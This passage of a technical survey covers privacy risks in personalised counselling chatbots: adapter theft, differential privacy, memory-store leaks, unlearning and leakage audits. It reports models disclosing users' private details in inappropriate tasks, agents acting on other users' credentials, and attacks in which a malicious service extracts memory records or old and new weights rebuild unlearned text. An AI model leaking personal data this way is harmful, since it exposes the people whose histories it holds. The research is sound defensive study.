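In Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach's *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), each user has a file of 2 to 5 megabytes. It holds a small LoRA adapter, a few numbers that steer the model towards certain subjects, and vectors that shift its style. The researchers warn that someone who stole the file could load it into their own copy of an open model.

The thief may already know whose file it is and want to learn what her messages said. He could measure how much the adapter raises a sentence's probability above the public model's, as Ran and colleagues did in their membership attacks on LoRA models. If Mark had the file, he could compare the increase for a sentence about drinking with the increase for one about gambling, both written in her style. A large increase for the drinking sentence would not prove that she had a drinking problem, since she might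 have written about her father's. Mark could also have the model generate messages in her style and look for facts he recognised.

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues report attacks of this kind. The closest evidence comes from adapters trained on larger datasets, on which Ran and colleagues' best attack was almost perfect after ten epochs. A personal adapter might leak more because it trains on few texts, or less because it is often very small.

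### Why strong privacy makes an adapter impersonal

Person-level differential privacy could protect the woman from Mark, but it would leave her adapter hardly personalised to her. *A Generative Framework for Personalized Learning and Estimation* (2022) defines the guarantee for a dataset with a single user. The guarantee must hold between any two possible histories, so under strong privacy, training on a stranger's history must be nearly as likely to produce her adapter as training on her own.

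Suppose there are 100 kinds of user, and every adapter suits only one kind. An adapter trained without looking at the history would suit its owner 1% of the time. With differential privacy, each of the other 99 histories must produce the adapter that suits her at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as often as her own history does (ignoring $\delta$). The chances of the 100 kinds of adapter cannot add up to more than 1, so the average chance that an adapter suits its owner is at most

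$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+99}$$

This is 2.7% at ε = 1, 35.5% at ε = 4 and 96.8% at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the adapter can be personal, but anyone who can tell which kind of user it suits can identify the user's kind just as reliably.

The operator could instead protect each message separately. The adapter could then learn the user's general habits while hiding a single mention of drinking. But the protection weakens if the user mentions drinking in 30 messages. Training on a history of 300 messages also needs as much noise as training on data from a clinic with 300 clients, where the noise hid even a pattern shared by 10% of them.

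### Joint differential privacy

A user doesn't need protection from her own data, so joint differential privacy limits only what other people can learn about her. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) explains that any information that may pass between users must be differentially private, while each user can make full use of her own.

Let $M_{-i}(D)$ be everything that a training procedure outputs to people other than user $i$. Joint differential privacy requires that, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in her data,

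$$\Pr[M_{-i}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_{-i}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

*Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the billboard model. The server trains the shared part of the model with person-level differential privacy and publishes it, as if on a billboard. Each user then combines it with her own data to compute a personal part, without adding noise. Other people's models depend on her data only through the published part, and further computation cannot weaken its privacy guarantee.

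In *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025), the parameters for user $i$ have the form

$$\theta_i = U v_i$$

where $U$ is a shared $d \times k$ matrix and $v_i$ contains only $k$ personal numbers. If $d$ is 4,000 and $k$ is 8, the 32,000 shared numbers need privacy protection, but many people's data help to determine them. The woman's eight numbers can be exact. The adapters by Sui and colleagues, with eight numbers per user, have a similar structure, so a developer might be able to add joint differential privacy by training their shared components privately.

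*Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) also gives each user a sparse correction, which changes only a few parameters. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, one algorithm achieves the lowest possible error for a model with shared and personal parameters. These results are for mathematical models much simpler than a chatbot, so it is still unknown how much quality a counselling model would lose.

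An operator with few users can use a public model as the shared part and train only personal adapters, so training doesn't carry information from one user to another.

Joint differential privacy assumes that only the user sees what her personal model writes. If she asks it to write an email to her manager, the guarantee does not cover what the manager learns from that email.

### From a message to a memory

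A memory store might turn a user's message into the note "partner is Mark; drinking again since May", though she may never have asked it to. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. The AI had initiated most of them, and they often contained psychological or personal information.

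When she writes again, the software may find the relevant notes by comparing numerical vectors that represent her message and each note. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants increasingly use a simpler design that adds all the notes to every conversation. The model then has the note about drinking in its prompt even when she wants help with a spreadsheet.

#### Leaks between users

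If many people share one memory store, a search for one user's notes can return another's. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and keeps earlier questions as examples. With 30 prompts, an attacker with ordinary access recovered 50 of the 200 stored questions. Changing how the agent searched its memory reduced that number to between 20 and 27.

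Leaks also happen without an attacker. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), searches within a single organisation's store returned a memory that the agent should not have received in 43.9% of 164 tests. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents acted on other users' login details, mainly when the store had none for the current user and the other person's note read as if it were the current user's. By the same logic, a model could link a note that says only "partner is Mark" to the wrong user.

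*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which an operator could block leaks between users by separating their memory stores, filtering searches by owner, or checking the owner of each result. Software faults can still defeat this separation. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI*, reports that a fault in a software library exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles and personal information to other users. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) lists another possible leak, through temporary caches that operators may share between users to save computing power.

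Giving each user a separate memory store also doesn't control what an agent sends out. To book an appointment, an agent may pass details from memory to an outside service. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious service can exploit this to obtain much more. In simulations with separate stores, their attack extracted 47% of the records after 20 user requests that involved the service, and 80% with no limit on requests. An operator therefore has to restrict what leaves the store as well as who can search it.

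### The right fact in the wrong setting

A woman might want her doctor to know about her drinking but not her manager. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of its setting. A model with access to stored memories about her therefore has to select the ones appropriate to each message.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each had about 147 personal details in memory and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 took the viewpoints of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and labelled which details each task required and which were inappropriate to share. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three viewpoints agreed.

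Each task was run five times. The violation rate is the share of details that a model revealed at least once where it should not have. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In the published examples, a model disclosed a new dose of blood pressure medicine to a financial aid office and a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office.

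A violation rate of 25.1% means that about a quarter of the details leaked at least once across the relevant tasks, not that a quarter of messages leaked something. The rate therefore rises as the assistant does more tasks. With one run per task, GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. A rate of 9.6% is about 14 details per person over 40 messages, which is still a lot for someone who uses an assistant to write emails.

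Other features of the test make the exact rates uncertain. GPT-5 was both a labeller and one of the models tested, and the standard prompt included an instruction to consider the memories when writing. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published dataset because many labels are missing and many memories make sense only together. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out disputed ones. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

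Attitudes to privacy also differ between people, so *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy labels on individual survey answers. The same kind of fact can therefore be private for one user and not for another.

*CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, also found frequent leaks in simulated workplace tasks, with violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

#### Why filters and warnings help only partly

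In the CIMemories benchmark, telling GPT-5 to share only what was necessary reduced privacy violations, but the model also left out more of the necessary details. Step-by-step reasoning worked better in one Qwen model, reducing violations with hardly any loss of necessary details. Violations rose steadily as memory held more details that were inappropriate to share, which is a good reason to store less.

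Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether memories distort replies to unrelated questions. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, with a range of 4% to 91%. The researchers had searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three replies was bad, so ordinary conversations should go wrong less often.

Another defence tested was to retrieve only notes that closely matched the question. On average, the strictest setting cut inappropriate use of memories from 50% to zero, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the notes had smaller effects, reducing inappropriate use from 50% to 31% and raising failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%.

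Filters can also miss facts that no single note contains. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an appointment date, a booking code, and a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. Each looks harmless, but together they reveal when and where the user goes to counselling. An assistant might then mention the counselling in a packing list.

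Yang and colleagues tested 288 invented cases with six memory systems. The model revealed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although it was instructed not to volunteer private facts. When the prompt contained the full conversations, the model revealed the secret in 22.9% of cases. The memory systems reduced the risk partly because they lost some of the clues, but the model also revealed less when they kept all the necessary details.

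Combining a memory store with fine-tuning may increase the privacy risk. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning even for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can make the model worse at selecting which memories to share. An operator who adds a personal adapter should therefore test it together with the memory store.

### Comparing ways to isolate personal data

On-device training keeps the woman's history and adapter on her phone. This protects her from the operator and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from Mark if he knows her passcode. If the phone is too weak to run the model, the app may have to send her notes to a server.

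Encryption at rest makes stored files unreadable without a key, so a stolen disk is of little use. The software still has to decrypt the files to use them. Encryption at rest therefore does not address session hijacking, because a server may treat an attacker who takes over a user's session as that user. Ofonagoro (2026) reports a flaw of this kind in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*.

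Confidential computing protects data while a server is using them. The processor runs the model in an isolated area of memory, which it encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. Before a user's phone sends any private data, it checks a signed report of which program is running in that area. This protects her from a curious employee of the operator if the chip is secure and the program doesn't leak data, but it doesn't stop the model's replies from revealing, for example, her drinking to her manager.

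An operator can also restrict who may use an adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on raw data and others on masked or noisy data, and loads the raw-data adapters only for requests with the right key. The operator still has to encrypt the adapter files, because someone who steals an unencrypted one can use it without going through the service.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails | What deletion removes |
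|---|---|---|---|
| On-device training | Only she can open the phone | Shared passcodes, spyware, cloud backups | The files on the phone, but not backups |
| Encryption at rest | The key is safe and separate from the files | Stolen keys, insiders with access, hijacked sessions | All encrypted copies, if the operator destroys every copy of the key |
| Confidential computing | The chip and the program are secure | Hardware flaws, faulty programs, revealing replies | The working copy, but not stored files |
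| Separate adapters | The server loads the right file and keeps her data out of shared weights | Stolen files, mix-ups between users | What only her adapter learned, but not the original messages |
| Memory controls | The settings cover every copy of a note | Hidden summaries, logs, outside services | The chosen note, but not necessarily summaries or logs |

### Deleting the disclosure

If the woman wants the app to forget only her drinking, the operator has to retrain her adapter without the messages that mention it. Retraining one small adapter on one person's history is manageable, and much easier than removing her data from shared weights.

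If a user wants everything erased, the operator can delete her whole adapter. Schneider and colleagues tested this by generating text without loading a user's adapter and comparing its word frequencies with those of text from the unpersonalised model. The results passed in 82% of comparisons for one model and 89% for the other. Both sides of each comparison used the same model without the adapter, so the failures probably came from random variation and are not evidence of leftover data. A looser threshold raised the pass rates to 97% and 99%. The test cannot show that deletion was complete, because it would give the same result if a copy of the adapter remained in a backup.

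When a user deletes a conversation about their drinking, the note saved from it in a memory store may remain. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary can survive for 30 more days after a user deletes the ChatGPT conversation it came from. The operator must also find and delete notes that combine the drinking with other facts, the vectors used for searching, and any logs, unless a court has ordered it to keep them.

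None of these deletions can undo a disclosure the assistant has already made. If it has emailed her manager about the drinking, he will still know after the operator has erased every file.

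## Synthetic data, filtering and unlearning

Erasing one person's data is harder when the developer has trained a single model on many clients' records. The developer can try to keep private details out of the weights by training on synthetic conversations or filtering the real ones. If the details are already in the weights, the developer can try to remove them, which is called unlearning.

### How developers make synthetic dialogues

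A language model writes a synthetic dialogue from a seed case, which can be invented or can come from a real person's questionnaire, forum post or therapy session. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) started from 76 therapy sessions with six patients and reduced each session to a graph of psychological processes, in which an arrow might show that fear of judgement increases overthinking. GPT-4o then invented client profiles to fit each graph. Difficulty adapting to new roles, for example, became a 37-year-old chef's move to a new restaurant in one profile and a widowed father's struggle to balance work and family in another. GPT-4o then wrote a dialogue from the graph, the profile and a list of techniques that the real counsellor had used.

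A developer can also have two models play the client and the counsellor. *CATCH* (2025) instructs the client model to maintain a given attitude and lets it end the session once the client's negative thoughts are resolved, but not before 20 turns. Another option is critique and revision, in which a second model checks a draft against counselling guidelines and the first model rewrites it. Mandal and colleagues tried up to three such rounds but dropped them because they more than doubled the cost without clearly improving the dialogues.

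Clinicians ranked the *Graph2Counsel* dialogues above those from three earlier synthetic datasets, but this doesn't show that they can fully replace real sessions. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compared ten counselling datasets and found that synthetic clients often felt better by the end, as real ones did, but responded less to what the counsellor had just said. In two of the datasets, clients often jumped from self-doubt to hope. Using separate models for the client and counsellor did not solve the problem. A chatbot trained on such dialogues may learn when clients tend to recover without learning which replies help them. The only fully human dataset consisted of peer-support chats, so the gap between synthetic dialogues and professional therapy could be different. *CounselTraj* (2026) reports that synthetic dialogues are also much shorter than role-played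 sessions with human counsellors.

### When the seed or the generator comes from real people

The privacy of a synthetic dialogue depends on how much of the seed remains in it. PsyDial, one of the datasets compared by Gong and colleagues, keeps the real counsellor's words and has a model rewrite only the client's. If the counsellor asked "Have you visited Daniel since the fire?", the question would reveal the teacher's story even if a model had invented all the teacher's answers.

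A graph contains far less information than the session it represents. In *Graph2Counsel*, clinical experts checked each graph for identifying details before GPT-4o received it. The graphs average 11 processes and 58 arrows, so each may well be unique to one session. To identify the person, however, an attacker would need another source that described them in the same terms, and few such sources exist. This is a reasonable argument that the risk is low, but it sets no mathematical limit on what a graph can reveal.

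The generator is a separate risk because, if fine-tuned on real notes, it can copy them into its output. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested this by planting five canaries, artificial texts containing details such as names and addresses, in the training data 100 times each. Without differential privacy, three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes. Repeating each canary 100 times makes this a severe test, but it shows that synthetic notes can still expose private details from the training data.

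A generator that never saw the clinic's records may still have memorised other people's. Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, studied this with Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining data included the Enron emails. They fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on new emails written by the largest one, and the smaller models then revealed more real personal information from the Enron emails than they had before fine-tuning. The paper gives the increase as over 20% in its abstract and over 50% in its introduction, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Fine-tuning on invented counselling dialogues might, in the same way, make a model more likely to repeat a real confession it had memorised from a web forum.

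### Synthetic text with differential privacy

A developer can limit what the generator reveals by training it with DP-SGD and then sampling from it. Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged, add noise to statistics about the private texts, and use the noisy statistics to guide generation. Either way, the developer can generate any amount of text and train any number of models on it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

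Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic text alone that a record was in the private data. They focused on unusual records and included each only once. When the generator was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of four datasets, one of which contained social media posts about drug side effects. On hospital discharge summaries the AUC was 0.64, but it reached 0.77 for patients with eight or more recorded conditions.

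With DP at privacy budgets (ε) from 0.5 to 4, the AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. Much of the leakage that Sun and colleagues conclude remains at every budget could be chance. They ran 100 trials per setting, about half with the target record included, so the AUC of an attack no better than guessing would have a standard error of about 0.05. They also reported the best of 32 attack scores, which could lift such an attack's AUC to around 0.6. On financial news, the best AUC rose from 0.60 at ε = 4 to 0.65 at ε = 0.5, when the stronger noise should have lowered it. The evidence for leakage without DP is much stronger, because an attack chosen without looking at the test results still scored 0.76 to 0.79.

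The same doubt applies to their finding that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. If scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest tenth makes up about 44% of the sum of the positive scores by chance.

DP makes synthetic text less useful, though how much depends on the measure. In *SynthTextEval* (2025), classifiers trained on text generated at ε = 8 were less accurate than those trained on synthetic text generated without DP, but the text without DP contained more identifiers from the real documents. The study of planted canaries found a smaller loss. Its notes scored 0.35 at ε = 8 and 0.37 without DP on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles real text and has a maximum of 1. Neither score is high, and resemblance to real text is weak evidence of clinical value. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026)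 cites earlier evidence that DP text can work worse for critical subgroups, as would be expected from the limits on learning about rare disorders.

### Removing duplicates and outliers

A clinic that trains a model on real records can at least remove repeated text. Deduplication software finds exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of the text and near copies by looking for shared runs of words, then keeps one version. Clinics need the near-copy search for notes that therapists copy forward and edit. Neither search would remove the name "Daniel" from 30 sessions that otherwise have little wording in common.

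The developer could also attack its own model to find the most exposed records, then retrain without them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* on image classifiers trained with 50,000 pictures. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, their membership attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed ones. They therefore expected a rate of 0.1% after removing the other 5,000 and retraining, but the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining pictures.

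This seems to happen because a record is unusual only in comparison with the others. Suppose the teacher is the most exposed client in a practice, followed by a fisherman who is afraid of the sea. Removing her record may make him the easiest to detect, although his own file has not changed. Carlini and colleagues found the same effect after they removed duplicate pictures.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025) found that in language models too, removing some people's data can expose other people's. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text containing real email addresses, each of which appeared once, and tried to extract the addresses with 25,000 prompts. When they removed every extracted address, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts, new addresses came out. The prompts stopped extracting addresses only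 after four rounds, and other prompts might still have worked. The first model had found the newly exposed addresses easier to predict than those that never came out, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

Removing a random tenth of the addresses from the training data also exposed addresses that had not been exposed before. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so random variation between training runs does not explain the result. Adding addresses to the training data also led models to reveal more of the original ones in 41 of 45 comparisons.

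Whether filtering out some examples exposes others depends on the training method. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) combined a filter with differentially private (DP) training at ε = 10 and found no sign that the filter exposed other examples. A DP guarantee holds for every possible dataset, so it still covers the remaining people after someone else's records are removed.

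### Names that appear only in the input

A hospital might train a model to read a patient's file and write a follow-up plan that contains no names. The model can still memorise the names in the file, because training programs often compute the loss over the input as well as the output.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, published in January 2026, measured this on 26,306 German discharge summaries, 2,553 German pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. The researchers mostly used LoRA to fine-tune the version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. They prompted it with the 50 tokens before a name in the training data and checked whether it produced the name. In a stronger version of the test, they also gave the name's first letter. A looser count included any output that matched a name in the dataset,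 even one from another record.

Many of these matches were guesses. On the financial documents, the model completed 10.0% of items correctly before it had seen any of them and 11.3% after fine-tuning. On the discharge summaries, rewording the prompt raised the number of different names in the looser count from 1,334 to 17,725. But the original model produced 17,282 with the same wording, so almost none of that increase shows memorisation.

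#### What affected leakage

The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition in other studies. The researchers suggest that context matters more, since the model rarely memorised names in page headers, though these were among the most frequent. However, their analysis used the looser count, and guessed names would weaken any link with frequency.

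Several other factors made a difference:

- **Prompt length:** Success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens, and little after that.
- **Language:** Names in English and Spanish documents leaked more than those in German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by two to four percentage points.
- **Model size:** Larger models produced more correct names even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generally added to the count in models with fewer than four billion weights, but not consistently in those with eight to twelve billion.
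- **Adapter size:** An adapter eight times as large produced the same total number of correct names, but 23 different ones instead of 17.

Hardly any names leaked from the pathology reports, perhaps because there were few reports and they contained fewer identifiers. Limiting the model's answers to a fixed format made no real difference.

#### Four remedies compared

The researchers compared DP training with three methods that target names directly. Regularisation alternates ordinary training steps with steps that discourage the model from predicting names. UnDial, an unlearning method used after fine-tuning, trains the model towards its own earlier predictions with the names made less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of passages to prefer the one with names masked. All three need a list of names in the data, so they don't directly target a nickname that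 the detection software missed.

These results for the discharge summaries are averages over five training runs for most methods and three for DP. The task score measures how similar the follow-up plans were to the doctors' own.

| Training | Task score | Correct names | Correct names, first letter given | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.523 | 1 | 25 | 1,940 |
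| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 1,562 |
| DP | 0.701 | 0 | 27.3 | 327 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 1.4 | 29.0 | 1,631 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 1,343 |

The researchers conclude that even the best methods reduced the leakage of correct names by only about 40%, from 45.6 to 27.3. But the original model already guessed 25 correctly before fine-tuning, so DP removed nearly all of the increase due to fine-tuning. The size of that increase is uncertain, because one run of ordinary fine-tuning produced 91 correct names while the other four produced between 29 and 36. The differences between DP, UnDial and DPO in the number of correct names are too small to rank the methods.

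Regularisation did badly in its only run on these records. The model produced correct names 2,006 times, though these included only 17 different names, and its task score fell to 0.677.

Other methods did better in other tests. With 32 randomly sampled answers per prompt, correct names appeared 71 times after ordinary fine-tuning, 91 times with DP and about 42 times with either UnDial or DPO. In a model with eight billion weights, DPO cut the looser count from 5,469 to 18, while DP cut it only to 1,177. These are single runs. DPO also trains a model to withhold names, so a low count does not prove that the weights no longer encode them. Applying DPO after DP did not combine their strengths.

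The loss in performance also varied. On the pathology reports, DP lowered the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, although there was almost no leakage to prevent. On the financial documents, accuracy fell from 87% to 75% with DP and 79% with DPO, and DP left the number of correct names almost unchanged.

In these experiments, differential privacy protected individual records, so it gave less protection to a name that appeared in many records, as Daniel's does in his sister's transcripts.

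### Retraining and approximate unlearning

If a client asks a developer to remove her data from a finished model, the most reliable method is exact unlearning, in which the developer deletes her records and retrains from a version that was not trained on them. *TRACE* (2026) describes this as requiring too much computation for modern language models, which is true of pretraining, but a clinic that fine-tunes an adapter can keep the public base model and retrain only the adapter. Dufour and Duncan's clinical model took hours to train, so a clinic with a similar amount of data could retrain every month.

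For larger services, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers split the data into groups (shards), train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. If all of the teacher's sessions are in one of ten shards, the developer only has to retrain that shard's model. This saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate, since ten requests from random clients would affect between six and seven of the ten shards on average. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the clients, which is a serious loss for a small practice.

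Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to forget. Because this can damage the whole model, gradient difference also keeps the loss low on the remaining data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{keep}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{forget}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Successful unlearning makes the model unlikely to produce the forgotten text, but its weights may still differ from those of a model that never saw the text. *FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that a rapid stream of unlearning requests can make the model much worse at everything else.

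### Recovering unlearned text

Developers often keep the old model for audits or in case an update goes wrong. *TRACE* shows that an attacker who has the weights from before and after approximate unlearning can use the difference to rebuild the deleted text. Each token has its own row of numbers in the model's first layer, and unlearning changes only the rows for tokens in the deleted text. This gives the attacker a short list of words. The attack then builds sentences from the list and scores each sentence $x$ by how much its perplexity (PPL) rose:

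$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(x)^{A}}$$

The exponent $A$ grows with the sentence's length and favours text that had low perplexity under the old model. With $A = 2$, a sentence whose perplexity rose from 3 to 200 would score about 22, and one whose perplexity rose from 20 to 22 would score 0.005.

When the developer used any of six unlearning methods to remove eight texts at a time from Llama-2-7B, the attack rebuilt 90 to 96% of them exactly. A search that used only the model from before unlearning recovered 8 to 38%, so unlearning had made the deleted texts much easier to find. When the developer removed 128 texts together, the attack still rebuilt 71 to 74%. It was far less successful after exact retraining, but still recovered a few texts.

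The attack may work less well on adapters, since LoRA usually leaves the first layer frozen and the attacker would not get the list of words. In a test on a smaller model, where the attacker could see only token probabilities, the attack rebuilt 55% of the texts instead of 76%. Deleting every copy of the old model would block the attack, but a developer can't do that once outsiders have downloaded the model.

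Attackers may also recover information from the new model alone. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *DurableUn* (2026) found that 8-bit compression did not bring back unlearned answers in adapter-based unlearning, but 4-bit compression did, most of all with the method that had removed them most effectively before compression.

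Newer unlearning methods make forgotten information less likely to return when a model is compressed or trained further. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorisation low after 4-bit compression. With *RepSelect* (2026), neither compression nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 percentage points. That test used hazardous biology, so the result may not hold for a patient's history.

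*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps on the secret itself. This is weak evidence of a privacy risk, because an attacker who can train on the secret already knows it.

### A patient who withdraws consent

Suppose the island teacher withdraws her consent after her clinic has trained a shared adapter on its clients' transcripts. What the law requires the clinic to erase may differ from what it can remove. If the transcripts carry a patient code, the clinic can find all 40 of hers, delete them and retrain the adapter from the public base model. It should then replace the old adapter everywhere and destroy any remaining copies, including those kept for rollback.

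The clinic also has to trace the synthetic data it made from her sessions. If she were one of the six patients behind the *Graph2Counsel* data, an average of about 127 of the 760 dialogues would derive from her. The clinic could leave them out of the next round of training, but it could not recall a dataset that others had already downloaded. This is a reason to record which patient each seed came from, and to restrict access to that record.

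Retraining without the teacher's data could expose the fisherman, so the clinic needs to test the new adapter for leaks about the remaining clients. Retraining also would not remove what other clients, such as her mother, had said about Daniel's arrest.

If the clinic had trained with person-level DP at ε = 1, the old adapter would already be close to one trained without the teacher's data, so she would face little extra risk while waiting for the next scheduled retraining. With record-level DP or no DP, the clinic has no such limit on her risk and should take the old adapter out of use until the new one is ready.

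## Auditing a model for leakage

Before a clinic releases a model, an auditor can attack it using texts that the auditor knows were in or out of the training data. The auditor measures how well the attack succeeds, and the clinic can compare the result with the privacy it promised.

### Canaries and exposure

Auditors often use canaries because they control exactly what the model saw. Suppose an auditor writes 1,024 copies of the sentence "My brother's name is …", each with a different invented name. A random draw decides which copy goes into the training data. After training, the auditor computes the model's loss on all 1,024 sentences and ranks them from lowest to highest. The planted sentence's exposure is

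$$\text{exposure}(z) = \log_2 |U| - \log_2 \text{rank}(z)$$

where $U$ is the set of candidates. Rank 1 gives an exposure of 10, rank 4 gives 8, and rank 512 gives 1.

If the model has memorised nothing about the planted name, every rank is equally likely. The chance of an exposure of 8 or more is then $2^{-8}$, or 0.4%, so a single canary at that level is strong evidence of memorisation. The average exposure of an unmemorised canary is about 1.44.

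The random draw matters because some names are easier to predict than others. If the auditor planted "Daniel" and kept names like "Osmund" as the alternatives, "Daniel" would rank near the top even if the model had not been trained on the planted text.

Auditors can also use canaries to imitate repeated details without exposing any real client. For example, a canary that appears 30 times can stand in for the brother's arrest, which the teacher mentions in 30 sessions.

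### A lower bound on ε

Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging this gives the smallest ε that is consistent with an attack's results:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If an attack finds 19% of the planted texts at a 5% false positive rate, the ratio of the two rates is 3.8 and ε must be at least 1.3. A δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes this bound. A developer who claimed ε = 1 has therefore made a mistake, perhaps by forgetting to clip the updates or to add up the privacy loss across rounds. A claim of ε = 8 may be right, but the audit doesn't confirm it.

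This calculation treats the two rates as exact, although the auditor only estimates them. If 19 of 100 planted texts are hits and 5 of 100 unused texts are false alarms, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 11.8% for the true positive rate and up to 11.3% for the false positive rate. Using these limits lowers the bound to 0.05, which is almost no evidence of leakage. With 3,000 texts of each kind and the same percentages of hits and false alarms, the bound is 1.1.

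The number of texts also limits what an audit can detect. Even an attack that made no mistakes on 100 planted and 100 unused texts would show only that ε is at least 3.3. With 3,000 of each, this lower bound could reach only 6.7, so the calculation could not show that a model's true ε was as high as 8.

In the definition, the true positive rate is the chance of detecting one text over many training runs. Auditors rarely train thousands of models, so they plant many canaries in one run and count each as a separate trial. Because these canaries share the same model and noise, a strict bound needs a formula that allows for dependence between the trials.

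#### Why a failed attack proves little

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, so a low result may only mean that the attack was weak. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the canaries. On a small Qwen model trained without differential privacy, the attacker found 4.2% of canaries at a 1% false positive rate with an earlier canary design, and 49.6% with the paper's own design. By the formula above, the bound rises from 1.4 to 3.9, but both figures are far too low because training without noise has no finite ε. In the same paper, an audit of a model with a theoretical ε of 4 gave a lower bound of only about 1.

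Audit results from one training run may not hold for another with the same ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that tuning DP-SGD for the best performance at a fixed privacy budget often makes measured privacy worse. An auditor should therefore test the model that the clinic will release.

### An audit of four fine-tuning methods

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked nine open models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Seven of them, from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, were pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile, so the researchers knew what their pretraining data contained.

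They fine-tuned the models on six datasets. Four resembled the pretraining data: books from the Pile, other books from the same source, computer code and Enron emails. The other two, German Wikipedia articles and a set of chat dialogues with summaries, were less like the pretraining data. The protected unit was a passage of 256 tokens.

The study compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, training only the last layer, and prefix tuning. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of vectors that the model processes before the text.

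The strongest attack compares a text's loss in the fine-tuned model with its loss in a reference model, then checks how unusual the ratio is among other texts. The reference was a "shadow" model, which the researchers fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. These are the average AUCs for Pythia 1B:

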